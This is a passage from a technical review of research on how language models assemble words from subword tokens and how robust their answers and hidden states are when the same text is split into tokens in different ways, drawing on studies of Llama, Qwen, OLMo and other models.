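Busigin and Pinter tested by which layer this information arrives by replacing the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. For two-token words, the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap. Three-token words took until layer 5, but six-token words took only until layer 6.

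The positions between the first and last tokens help pass the information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all of them at layer 2, canonicity at the last position fell by 9% for three-token words and by 21% for five-token words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and positions further along the word mattered in later layers. The model apparently has several overlapping routes from the first token to the last, which would explain why words with more tokens need so few extra layers.

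Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, saw intermediate stages of this process in newer models and in several languages, including English and Gujarati. In their example, the name "Layla" is split into "L" + "ay" + "la". The model could reproduce "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and the whole name from the hidden state at "la" in the fifth. They conclude that models often build a word by merging its opening tokens into larger and larger pieces.

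Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP played the same roles in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Positional encoding, the method a model uses to track token order, distinguished the models that assembled words in fewer layers from those that needed more. GPT-2 and OPT learn a separate vector for each absolute position, so an attention head has to compute from two such vectors whether one token comes just before another. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens.

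The six models with rotary encoding closed 80% of the gap by layers 1 to 3 for two-token words and by layers 5 or 6 for four-token words. The five with learned positions needed 5 to 10 layers for two tokens and 11 to 17 for four. BLOOM, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, was close to the rotary models for two-token words but did not reach 80% for four-token words until layer 17 of 30. That is past the middle of the network, so words are not assembled early in every model.

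Size, tokenizer and training text don't explain the difference. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it only at layer 5. Still, the twelve models differ in many ways, and Busigin and Pinter have not tested their explanation by training models that differ only in their position encoding.

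### Stored words or composed words

Researchers agree that attention gathers a word's tokens and that the MLPs do much of the remaining assembly, but they disagree on how the MLPs do it. Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve a stored word. In their experiment with typing errors, the MLP outputs began to resemble the intended word a few layers before the hidden state did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" + "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

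That result is partly built into the method, since removing the vectors that most resemble a word is bound to make the hidden state resemble it less. A second experiment avoids this problem. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked for the capitals, the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model evidently relied on those outputs to answer, but this alone doesn't show whether it had looked the name up or worked it out from the tokens.

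Busigin and Pinter infer that the layer 1 MLP composes words continuously instead of retrieving them, because they found no threshold or sudden step when they scaled its output. They multiplied the output by a factor α ranging from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal setting, and then declined.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because they scaled the MLP's output. In the earlier formula for a layer, where m is the MLP's output, their intervention gives

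h′ = h + a + αm.

If α changes gradually, so does h′, even if m is a stored vector that the MLP has looked up. A better test would vary the MLP's input, for instance by moving the attention signal in small steps from the signal for "err" to the signal for "po". If the MLP retrieves whole words, its output should switch fairly abruptly at some point; if it composes them, the output should change throughout.

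The two positions may also be closer than they sound, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which a word can combine several vectors from more than one layer. But the difference matters for the claim that later layers no longer depend on how a word was split. Strict retrieval would support that claim, because every split that led to the right entry would add the same vector. If the MLPs instead compose each word from the tokens they receive, different splits are more likely to give somewhat different results.

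### Layer 1 or the middle layers

Kaplan and colleagues place detokenization in the early to middle layers, while Busigin and Pinter trace it mainly to layer 1. Both studied Llama 2 7B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. Much of it probably comes from the different things they measured:

| Test in Llama 2 7B | Source | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The last token attends to the previous one more than separate words do | Kaplan and colleagues | 1–2 |
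| The hidden state is enough to close 80% of the gap for two-token words | Busigin and Pinter | 2 |
| The model can repeat a multi-token word from one vector | Kaplan and colleagues | 5–7 (peak) |
| A classifier separates words from nonwords | Kaplan and colleagues | 13 (peak) |
| The original word is the closest entry in the embedding table | Kaplan and colleagues | 15 (peak) |

Activation patching detects the point at which the last position holds enough information for the later layers to produce the right result. The state after layer 2 need not resemble the finished word, because 28 more layers process it before Busigin and Pinter measure the result. Comparing a hidden state with the embedding table is a stricter test, because it succeeds only when the word is already the closest match. It can fail even when the model represents the word in some other form.

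Kaplan and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their two methods of recovering a word peak eight to ten layers apart in the same model. The methods were also tested on different words, but it is hard to see why words that always come in several tokens would be recoverable so much earlier than common words that were split artificially. A reasonable reading is that attention gathers the tokens in layers 1 and 2, the model has a usable representation of the word soon afterwards, and the hidden state comes to resemble the word's own embedding only in the middle layers.

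Busigin and Pinter could zero any single MLP after layer 3 with almost no loss of canonicity, but Kaplan and colleagues did great damage by removing a few selected MLPs, which they believe act from about layer 3 or 4 onwards. Kaplan and colleagues chose the MLPs separately for each word and sometimes removed more than one, which may explain the conflict. Applying both measures to the same words and the same removals would show whether it does.

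Even if early layers assemble the word, later layers may still use its separate tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that, from layer 3 to layer 17, the last token of a two-token word attended less to its first token than a whole word attended to the word before it. But in six layers between 18 and 30, it attended more. Other evidence on whether traces of the tokens persist comes from studies that test directly whether information about the tokens fades, and from studies that recover words from single characters.

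### When assembly fails

Busigin and Pinter studied only English words that also exist as single tokens, because canonicity requires an intact version for comparison. Their splits therefore never appeared in the model's training, and the words are mostly common. Detokenization is most needed for words with no single-token version, which include rare words, technical terms and many names. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words, with the mixed results described above, but didn't isolate the parts of the model that assemble them.

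Models often fail to assemble even common words from subword tokens. Among the fifth of Busigin and Pinter's splits with the lowest canonicity (0.65 on average), only 24% led to the same most probable next token as the intact word, compared with 78% in the fifth with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average).

A mismatch isn't always serious, because several continuations may be about equally likely. After the intact word "median", the top prediction was "household", with a probability of about 11%. After "med" + "ian", a fairly successful split with a canonicity of 0.92, the top prediction was the fragment "et", at 8.5%, but "income" was still among the top three. Failed splits usually change the predictions much more. After "show" + "n", the model predicts "ights", which would complete "nights", just as it predicted the endings of "draft" and "diet" after "advance" + "d".

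The model can assemble "advanced" from "ad" + "vanced", whose pieces are not obviously helpful, but not from "advance" + "d", even though "advance" is a whole word closely related to "advanced". A lack of meaning in the tokens therefore doesn't explain these failures. The last token seems to matter more than the earlier ones, since the assembled word has to form at its position. A single letter such as "d" can begin or end many words, and the signal from "advance" is apparently too weak to settle which.

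Splits like "advance" + "d" are artificial, but typing errors occur in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues could not recover the intended word from any layer for about a third of the typing errors they tested.

Busigin and Pinter also found that they could usually predict failure from the hidden state after layer 2. A simple probe separated the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth with an AUROC of 0.94, or 0.97 when the words appeared in real sentences. Leaving out the middle three-fifths of splits makes the task easier, but the result still suggests that later layers seldom correct serious assembly errors from the first few layers.

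## Whether splitting the same text differently changes the answer

The second premise of the argument is that, beyond the early layers, a model's hidden states no longer depend on how the tokenizer split the text. If so, a model should give the same answer to a question however the question is split into tokens. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by entering the same question split in different ways and comparing the answers. Different answers count against the premise more strongly than matching answers support it, because quite different hidden states can lead to the same answer.

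### Twenty benchmarks in unfamiliar splits

Zheng and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind in English on three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to respond to requests. The questions came from 20 benchmarks (standard test sets) on subjects such as school science, common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. Each model received the questions in their canonical split, in a random split and as single characters. For the random split, Zheng and colleagues broke the canonical tokens into smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, with every possible way of doing so equally likely.

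They report the results as retention, which is the score on the alternative split divided by the score on the canonical one:

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Retention above 90% on splits absent from training is impressive, and it would be hard to explain if the models could not assemble words from unfamiliar pieces. But retention can flatter a model on multiple-choice questions, where guessing already earns some marks. On a set of difficult science questions with four options each, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when it received single characters. That is a retention of 42%, but guessing would give 25%, so the share of its advantage over guessing that survived was only

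(32.4 − 25) / (77.0 − 25) ≈ 0.14.

Qwen-2.5 fell only from 86.4% to 83.8% on the same questions. But on a test where it had to choose which of two things a pronoun refers to, it fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, which is no better than guessing.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely text was split by making the tokenizer skip some of its merges at random. Performance generally declined as the token sequences grew longer, which would not happen if models were fully invariant to how text is split.

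The models did somewhat better when they wrote short answers than when they picked an option. They wrote these answers in canonical tokens even when the question was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this helped because each model soon had some of its own canonical tokens in its context. If they are right, part of the robustness comes from the model's output rather than from how its early layers processed the question.

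### Splits that improve the answer

Invariance rules out improvements as well as losses, and Zheng and colleagues found several large improvements. They built four tasks for Llama-3.1 8B in which they expected a different split to help:

| Task | Canonical split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
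| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

For arithmetic, they grouped the digits in threes from the right. Singh and Strouse's experiment used commas to produce the same grouping, but they did it without changing the text. For the other three tasks, they split the text into single characters.

Three of these results are compatible with the view that token quirks are peripheral, because they involve letters and digits, where such quirks are expected. The result for programs is harder to reconcile with that view. The model had to read some code and choose among four descriptions, such as "Program to check if a matrix is symmetric", and the right choice depends on what the code does. The test had 4,800 questions in six programming languages.

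It is not clear why single characters helped here. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they may give the model more direct access to spelling. Another possibility is that the model benefited from extra processing, because single characters spread the code over many more positions. Jain, Day and Can (2026) point out in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that a transformer computes token by token, so a finer split changes the computation even when the text stays the same. If extra processing explains the improvement, the result is evidence against invariance but tells us little about the model's grasp of programming.

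Jain and colleagues also found programming problems that OLMo-2 7B solved only with an alternative split. They let the model try each problem many times, either by sampling varied answers to the canonical split or by giving it many different splits and taking its most probable answer to each. The model solved more problems overall when they sampled varied answers to the canonical split.

### Base models imitate what they take for misspellings

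Developers train a language model in at least two stages. They first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then fine-tune it on requests paired with good responses. The three models in the benchmark test had been through both stages. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models everyday requests split into single characters, the replies were close to gibberish. At best, 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. Still, one base model had evidently identified the subject of its request. Asked for a recipe by someone who liked having guests, it began "I aam glade tio hear" and later mentioned "gauests at your hoome".

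Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently even to untidy requests.

They tested this explanation on 500 common words, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B. In one task the model received a word in single characters and had to repeat it, correcting any typing errors. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%, so tuning had hardly changed their ability to recognise the word. (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* looks for the recovered word in the hidden states.)

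In the other task, the model had to say which of two words was misspelled. One was a misspelling in canonical tokens, such as "farme", and the other was the correct word, "farmer", split into single characters. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores fit the proposal that both words look misspelled to the model, but a model that was simply bad at spotting misspellings would score the same.

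To find out which part of instruction tuning produces the fluent replies, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. After ordinary tuning, 79% of the words in its replies to requests split into single characters were common English words. This fell to 7% when they removed the markers that separate the request from the response, and to 18% when they kept the markers but put them in the middle of ordinary passages, with no real request. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked in place of the usual markers. The fluent replies seem to depend on training the model to treat the request and its own reply as separate turns.

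These experiments support the first premise of the argument, since a base model that can repeat nine words in ten from single characters must be assembling them somehow. But they contradict the second premise. The misspelled replies show that information about the split reached the model's output, so some hidden states in every layer must have differed between the two splits.

A defender of the claim can adopt the weaker premise that one part of the hidden state carries the concept and is the same for every split, while another part records that the text looks odd. The fluent replies of instruction-tuned models fit this premise. But the same models answer ordinary questions less accurately when the text is split unusually, so the oddness of the text has some effect on how they answer.

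### How much later training contributes

Jain and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B at each stage of its training on 164 programming problems in canonical and alternative splits. Success on alternative splits rose slowly during the first stage and sharply with instruction tuning, but success on the canonical split rose at the same times. Robustness is therefore hard to distinguish from general competence on this measure, which complicates the claim that robustness emerges with instruction tuning.

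They also found that OLMo-2 7B can make good use of text split in an unusual way. They gave it a passage in an alternative split, said the next passage was identical, and measured how well it predicted that second passage in canonical tokens. The average negative log probability per token fell from about 2.5 without the first passage to about 0.06 with it, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of each token from about 8% to 94%.

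On the programming problems, however, alternative splits did more harm than typing errors, even though the splits left the text unchanged. The comparison is not quite even, because Jain and colleagues put typing errors only in the written description of each problem and changed one letter at a time, which may have disturbed less of the prompt than the splits did.

Developers can also train directly for robustness to different splits. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. When they trained it only on canonical splits, random splits at test time reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. When they varied the splits in training, accuracy stayed almost constant as the test splits became finer, and the model did no worse on canonical text.

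Questions about letters are an extreme case. With ten worked examples in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11.5 percentage points on them under alternative splits, but only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six benchmarks of science and common sense. Still, training on varied splits makes models less sensitive to how text is split, so early word assembly does not already make them invariant. The improvement also shows that a transformer can come much closer to invariance than ordinary training brings it.

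### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Responding to the split is reasonable when a prompt ends partway through a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after "natural language processin", a small Llama 3.2 model gave the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In the training text, "processing" was always a single token, so the sequence "process" + "in" indicates that the word is not "processing".

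Xu and colleagues looked for prompts where this happens naturally. Chinese has no spaces between words, German joins words into long compounds, and code often runs punctuation marks together, so a prompt can end with a complete word or symbol and still stop in the middle of a token. They asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. In Chinese, Qwen3 32B continued correctly 93.9% of the time when the supplied text ended at a token boundary and 15.4% when it ended inside a token. Across the models and types of text, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

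The models could still track what they were repeating. When Xu and colleagues used a method that considers every token sequence consistent with the prompt, Qwen3 32B scored 100% in all three settings. They distinguish this failure to generate an unusual split from the ability to understand one earlier in a text. The failure is strong evidence against strict invariance, but it only weakly supports the claim that tokens affect concepts.

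Models sometimes generate unusual splits when an instruction discourages the normal one. In the word-replacement trials of *Say Anything but This*, one failed replacement for "unbelievable" was the same word, split as "un" + "bel" + "ievable". Such failures persisted in the larger models.

### Languages other than English

English is a favourable case, because tokenizers devote much of their vocabulary to it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and science questions. They split the whole question differently, including any answer options, and averaged the results for random splits over five draws. The table gives the average fall in score relative to the canonical split:

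| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In Zheng and colleagues' English test, Llama-3.1 8B lost only about 12% under random splits. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they used different tasks and drew their random splits differently. Results also varied greatly by language within Ghosh and Jyothi's study. English scores fell little as the splits became finer, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian scores fell much more in some models. Chinese was fairly robust, as it was in a small check by Zheng and colleagues, where Qwen-2.5 lost only 2 to 4 points on two Chinese benchmarks.

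Ghosh and Jyothi connect the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. For the science questions, they fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a language model answers correctly in an alternative split, given its answer in the canonical split and the question's fragmentation. In English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11, so one extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or about 0.33. In Basque, the coefficient was −0.14, which gives a factor of 0.87. Fragmentation therefore matters much more in some languages than in others, but Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they have not separated it from other influences, such as how much training text a language has.

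Alternative splits usually contain more tokens, so longer input might explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this by repeating the science questions with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but it barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French. They conclude that the token boundaries themselves matter, which is convincing for languages like Hungarian and Arabic but not for English or French.

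A model can also look robust because its tokenizer allows few other ways to split the text. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Bengali almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only a few thousand valid splits, compared with about 10⁶⁴ under Gemma's. Splitting the Bengali science questions into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy from 57.7% to 53.0% and Gemma's from 65.6% to 47.0%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali and several similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

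The type of question did not have a consistent effect. Ghosh and Jyothi found that performance fell more on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, while Zheng and colleagues found the reverse. But in Ghosh and Jyothi's results, Gemma lost less on short answers than on multiple choice when it received single characters. Larger size helped a little. On reading comprehension, the relative loss under random splits was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

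They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions in many different splits. Its average accuracy across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical splits. The relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6%. The training improved the model's accuracy but did not noticeably reduce its sensitivity to the split, whereas Steger and colleagues obtained a much larger gain in robustness on a narrow task. Earlier work that Ghosh and Jyothi cite indicates that safety-trained behaviour can also change with the split.

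### Programs with the same meaning

All these experiments use splits that a tokenizer would not normally produce. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) instead studies ordinary changes in how people write code, which can also change the tokens. It applies 24 rules that change how a Java or Python program looks but not what it does. Six change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst", and 18 add a space where the programming language ignores it. In one case, adding a space before "factorial" changed the tokens from ".factor" + "ial" to "." + " factorial", and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right.

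Li and colleagues gave nine models 1,546 problems from eight benchmarks, which asked them to fix bugs, describe programs or translate them between the two languages. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, because problems that a model newly solves cancel out those it newly fails. They therefore measured sensitivity:

sensitivity = problems where the answer flips between right and wrong / problems that the rule changed.

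For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate model, sensitivity averaged 6.09% and reached 60% under one rule. Across all models, sensitivity averaged 9.26% for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules. The largest models were usually less sensitive to spacing than the smaller ones, but size made no significant difference for naming.

These rewrites test tokenization less cleanly than alternative splits do, because they change the text itself. Some of the new versions are also very rare. Li and colleagues found about 144 million instances of "()" in Java code on GitHub, but only about 195,000 of "( )". A model might handle the second form worse because it is unfamiliar, regardless of how it is tokenized.

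One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the tokens. Some rewrites changed how the tokenizer split the names in a program, and others didn't. Under the naming rules, DeepSeek-Coder 33B flipped on 10.8% of problems when the splits changed and 6.6% when they stayed the same. How names are split therefore seems to matter, but a good part of the sensitivity remains even when the splits don't change.

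Li and colleagues also compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B before and after each rewrite, at the last token of every changed sequence. The cosine similarity started near 0 at the input, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, then fell again at the output. A periphery and a core would produce roughly this pattern. But the similarity stayed low in the middle layers for two spacing rules, one adding a space inside empty parentheses and the other adding a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. Even where the similarity was high, the remaining differences clustered by rule, so the middle layers still carried information about which change had been made.

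Li and colleagues take the low similarity to mean that the model treats the two versions as different in meaning, and they say that models are most sensitive to these rules. Of these, only the rule for empty parentheses is also among the individual spacing rules they identify as most disruptive. The last token can also cover different characters before and after a rewrite, such as "()" in one version and ")" in the other, which would lower the similarity even if the model handled both programs equally well. Comparing hidden states for exactly the same text avoids this problem if both states come from the end of the same word.

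## Whether traces of the tokens persist in later layers

A model's answers often change with how the text is split into tokens, but we can't tell from the answers alone how much information about the tokens remains in the hidden states, or whether later layers use it. Researchers have looked for these traces directly, and the first results seemed to favour the view that they disappear.

### Token erasure

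*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that traces of individual tokens fade at the last position of a word or name. It used linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the highest-scoring one. At every layer, one probe was trained to predict the token at the current position, and others were trained to predict the three tokens before it and the one after it.

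In sentences about named subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not fall this way at other positions, even within the same name. In "Star Wars", for example, it fell at "Wars" but not at "Star".

The same thing happened at the end of ordinary words in 500 Wikipedia articles. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and such pieces may be of little use once the model has formed the whole word. The study proposes that the model overwrites them as it forms the word.

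If that is right, erasure should show where the words are. The study therefore scored sequences of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in them fell between layers 1 and 9. With Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences this method found in Wikipedia were multi-token words or names, but it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words. With Llama 3, only 5% were multi-token words or names, though some of the others were sensible phrases, such as "thank you for your understanding". Erasure seems to accompany the assembly of words but not to be a reliable sign of it. The evidence also comes only from English text and one family of models.

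### A failed probe and missing information

When a probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose u and v are two facts about a word's tokens, each recorded as 1 or −1, and the hidden state holds the two numbers u and uv. The state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when v is 1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when v is −1. No straight line separates the first two points from the other two, so no linear probe can read v reliably. But the state still determines v, because u × uv = v, and a later MLP could recover it because MLPs are nonlinear.

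Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that an ordinary transformer almost surely keeps enough information to identify its exact input. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of the input s, in a model with weights θ. If the weights start at random values and training consists of a finite number of ordinary steps, then with probability one

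s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all inputs up to the model's maximum length.

The proof takes two inputs and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights:

D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|².

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two inputs different states rules out the first case, and weights that make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where the inputs differ can do this. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training steps don't move randomly chosen weights onto the thin set.

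The single token "table" and the pair "ta" + "ble" are different inputs, so the theorem covers them. It also covers words in the middle of a text, because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position and would be the same if the text ended there. The theorem therefore rules out exact invariance, in which two splits lead to identical states, for practically every model.

The theorem ignores rounding in computer arithmetic, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for identical states in real models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. These were ordinary prompts with different wording, so the distances don't indicate how far apart the states would be if the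 same text were split into tokens in two different ways.

Nikolaou and colleagues could even reconstruct the input by trying candidates for each token in order until one reproduced the observed hidden state. Their method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needs the hidden states at every position in a layer. Recovering the whole input from the last position's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model whose inputs all remain distinct and one whose computation can be reversed in practice.

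Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails to find it. Their theorem is a good reason not to take token erasure literally, but it barely weakens the claim that token quirks are peripheral. It would hold even if the hidden states for two inputs differed only in the tenth decimal place. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show that a trained model keeps token information for any purpose. The claim requires only that concepts be approximately unaffected by token quirks, which depends on how large the differences are and whether later layers use them.

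### How far apart two splits remain

Jain and colleagues measured these differences in OLMo-2 7B at many points during its training. They gave the model programming problems in canonical and alternative splits and compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. If x is the canonical split and x′ an alternative one, the displacement from the canonical state at layer l is

dₗ = hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x).

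They averaged this vector over many alternative splits, then measured the length of the average and how widely the individual displacements varied around it. If each split moved the state in a different direction, the displacements would mostly cancel and the average would be short. A long average means that alternative splits tend to move the state the same way, which could happen if part of the state recorded that the text looked odd.

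Both measures fell considerably during training, but neither reached zero. The model learned to bring different splits of a text closer together, even though its training text contained only canonical splits. The results were similar for prompts with typing errors, so this may be part of a more general tolerance for untidy text.

The exception was the final layer, where the average displacement grew during training. Layer 32 of OLMo-2 differs from layer 31 only by a normalisation step, which rescales the vector. This step can't add information about the split, but it can enlarge an existing difference, and the model computes its next-token scores directly from the result. The measurements don't correct for the length of the hidden states. If that length changed during training, the change could account for some of the fall in the earlier layers and the rise in the last one.

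The remaining differences changed which programming problems the model solved. For five problems, Jain and colleagues tried 256 alternative splits each, and 20 of the 1,280 attempts produced a working program. They then merged neighbouring tokens in the successful splits, one pair at a time, keeping each merge only if the new program also passed its tests. This yielded 459 more successful splits for three of the problems and none for the other two. No series of merges reached the canonical split.

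For some problems, then, whole groups of related splits succeed, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation. But the differences between hidden states needn't be large to have this effect. A model writes a program one token at a time, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can determine which one it picks. The rest of the program follows from that choice.

### When similar states lead to different outputs

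Cosine similarity avoids the problem of vector length because it compares only direction. But it gives every direction equal weight, even though the model's output depends much more on some directions than on others.

Imagine a model whose hidden states have only two numbers, and take the states h = (10, 0.5) and h′ = (10, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) ≈ 0.995.

Now suppose that token A's score is 4 times the second number and token B's score is −4 times that number. In the first state, A scores 2 and B scores −2, which makes A about 55 times as probable as B, since e⁴ ≈ 55. In the second state, B is about 55 times as probable as A. The large first number makes the states look almost identical, but it doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

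Something similar can happen in real models. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, cite earlier findings that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity of hidden states. In their own experiments, they compared the states at a word such as "bank" in sentences that use it in different senses. They also converted the states at each layer into predictions of the next token and measured how far those predictions differed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The averages for GPT-2 Small were as follows:

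| Layers | Cosine distance (1 − similarity) | KL divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.069 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.215 | 10.70 |
| Late | 0.167 | 16.45 |

Between the middle and late layers, the states became more similar while the predictions moved further apart. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern. When Scott and colleagues copied a late state from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. So the states still contained the information that made the predictions differ, even though they looked similar. However, a late patch leaves few layers that could change the outcome.

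The study is weaker evidence about meaning than Scott and colleagues suggest. In one of their sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before "river", so the state at "bank" can't reflect the river. Some of the difference between sentences must come from whatever else precedes the word. They also acknowledge that they didn't correct for how similar hidden states are in general. These objections don't weaken the warning about cosine similarity, because it doesn't depend on why the two states differ.

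In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter found that the more similar a split word's state was to the intact word's, the less the predictions that followed diverged (a correlation of −0.86). But this is a tendency across many words, and two similar states can still differ in a way that affects predictions. The high similarity that Li and colleagues found in the middle layers for rewritten programs therefore doesn't establish that those layers had discarded information about the tokens.

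### What models keep of a word's form

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, examined what kind of information fades. They compared six models on 3,432 English words that each model can read as one token or as two, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They ran the two tokens through the model separately and added the resulting vectors. Then they trained simple probes on these sums and on the whole-word vectors to predict one property of the word's content and one of its form.

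For content, the probe had to distinguish words that divide into meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", from those that don't, such as "dog". Its accuracy was above 80% throughout the layers of all six models, compared with about 56% for guessing. For form, the probe had to predict the number of letters in the word. Its accuracy was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the output, and the size of the drop varied between models.

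They also tested how closely the summed vectors matched those of the whole words. They rotated one set of vectors to line up with the other as well as possible, then checked whether the nearest whole word was the right one. On both tests, the models fell into the same three groups:

| Models | Word length | Match between summed tokens and whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | Fairly stable | High throughout |
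| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Fades in the middle, then returns | Good at first, weaker in later layers |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Fades fastest | Moderate at the embeddings, then almost none |

The poor match in the Llama models came partly from running the two tokens separately. When Peng and colleagues ran them together, so that the model could use the first token when processing the second, the match was high in those models' middle layers. Transformers normally assemble words this way, so the results for separate tokens are weak evidence of whether the Llama models can assemble words.

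"limit" has five letters whether the model receives it as one token or two, so word length is also not a trace of the split. A model that represented the word identically in both cases could still record its length. The results do count against the simpler view that the middle layers of every model represent only meaning and discard the surface form of the text. Some models keep much of that form, and Datta and colleagues likewise found that letter counts can be read from most layers of small models.

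Losing information about the form of words quickly doesn't seem to make a model robust. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with single characters, Llama 3.1 8B lost a larger share of its score than Qwen2.5 7B, even though Llama loses word length faster. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if robustness came from losing this information, Llama's score should have dropped less.

### Recovering words from single characters

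In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of robustness. They argue that a model given single characters first recovers the usual tokens in its hidden states and then works with those. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B with four sets of multiple-choice questions.

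To detect recovery, they compared the hidden state at each character with the embedding table and listed the five closest tokens. If T is the set of tokens in the canonical split and P the set of all tokens listed at a given layer, the recovery score for that layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the canonical tokens appeared somewhere in the lists. This measure could count a token that appeared by chance at an unrelated position. When Yang and colleagues counted a token only if it appeared at the position of one of its own characters, the scores fell slightly but the patterns stayed the same.

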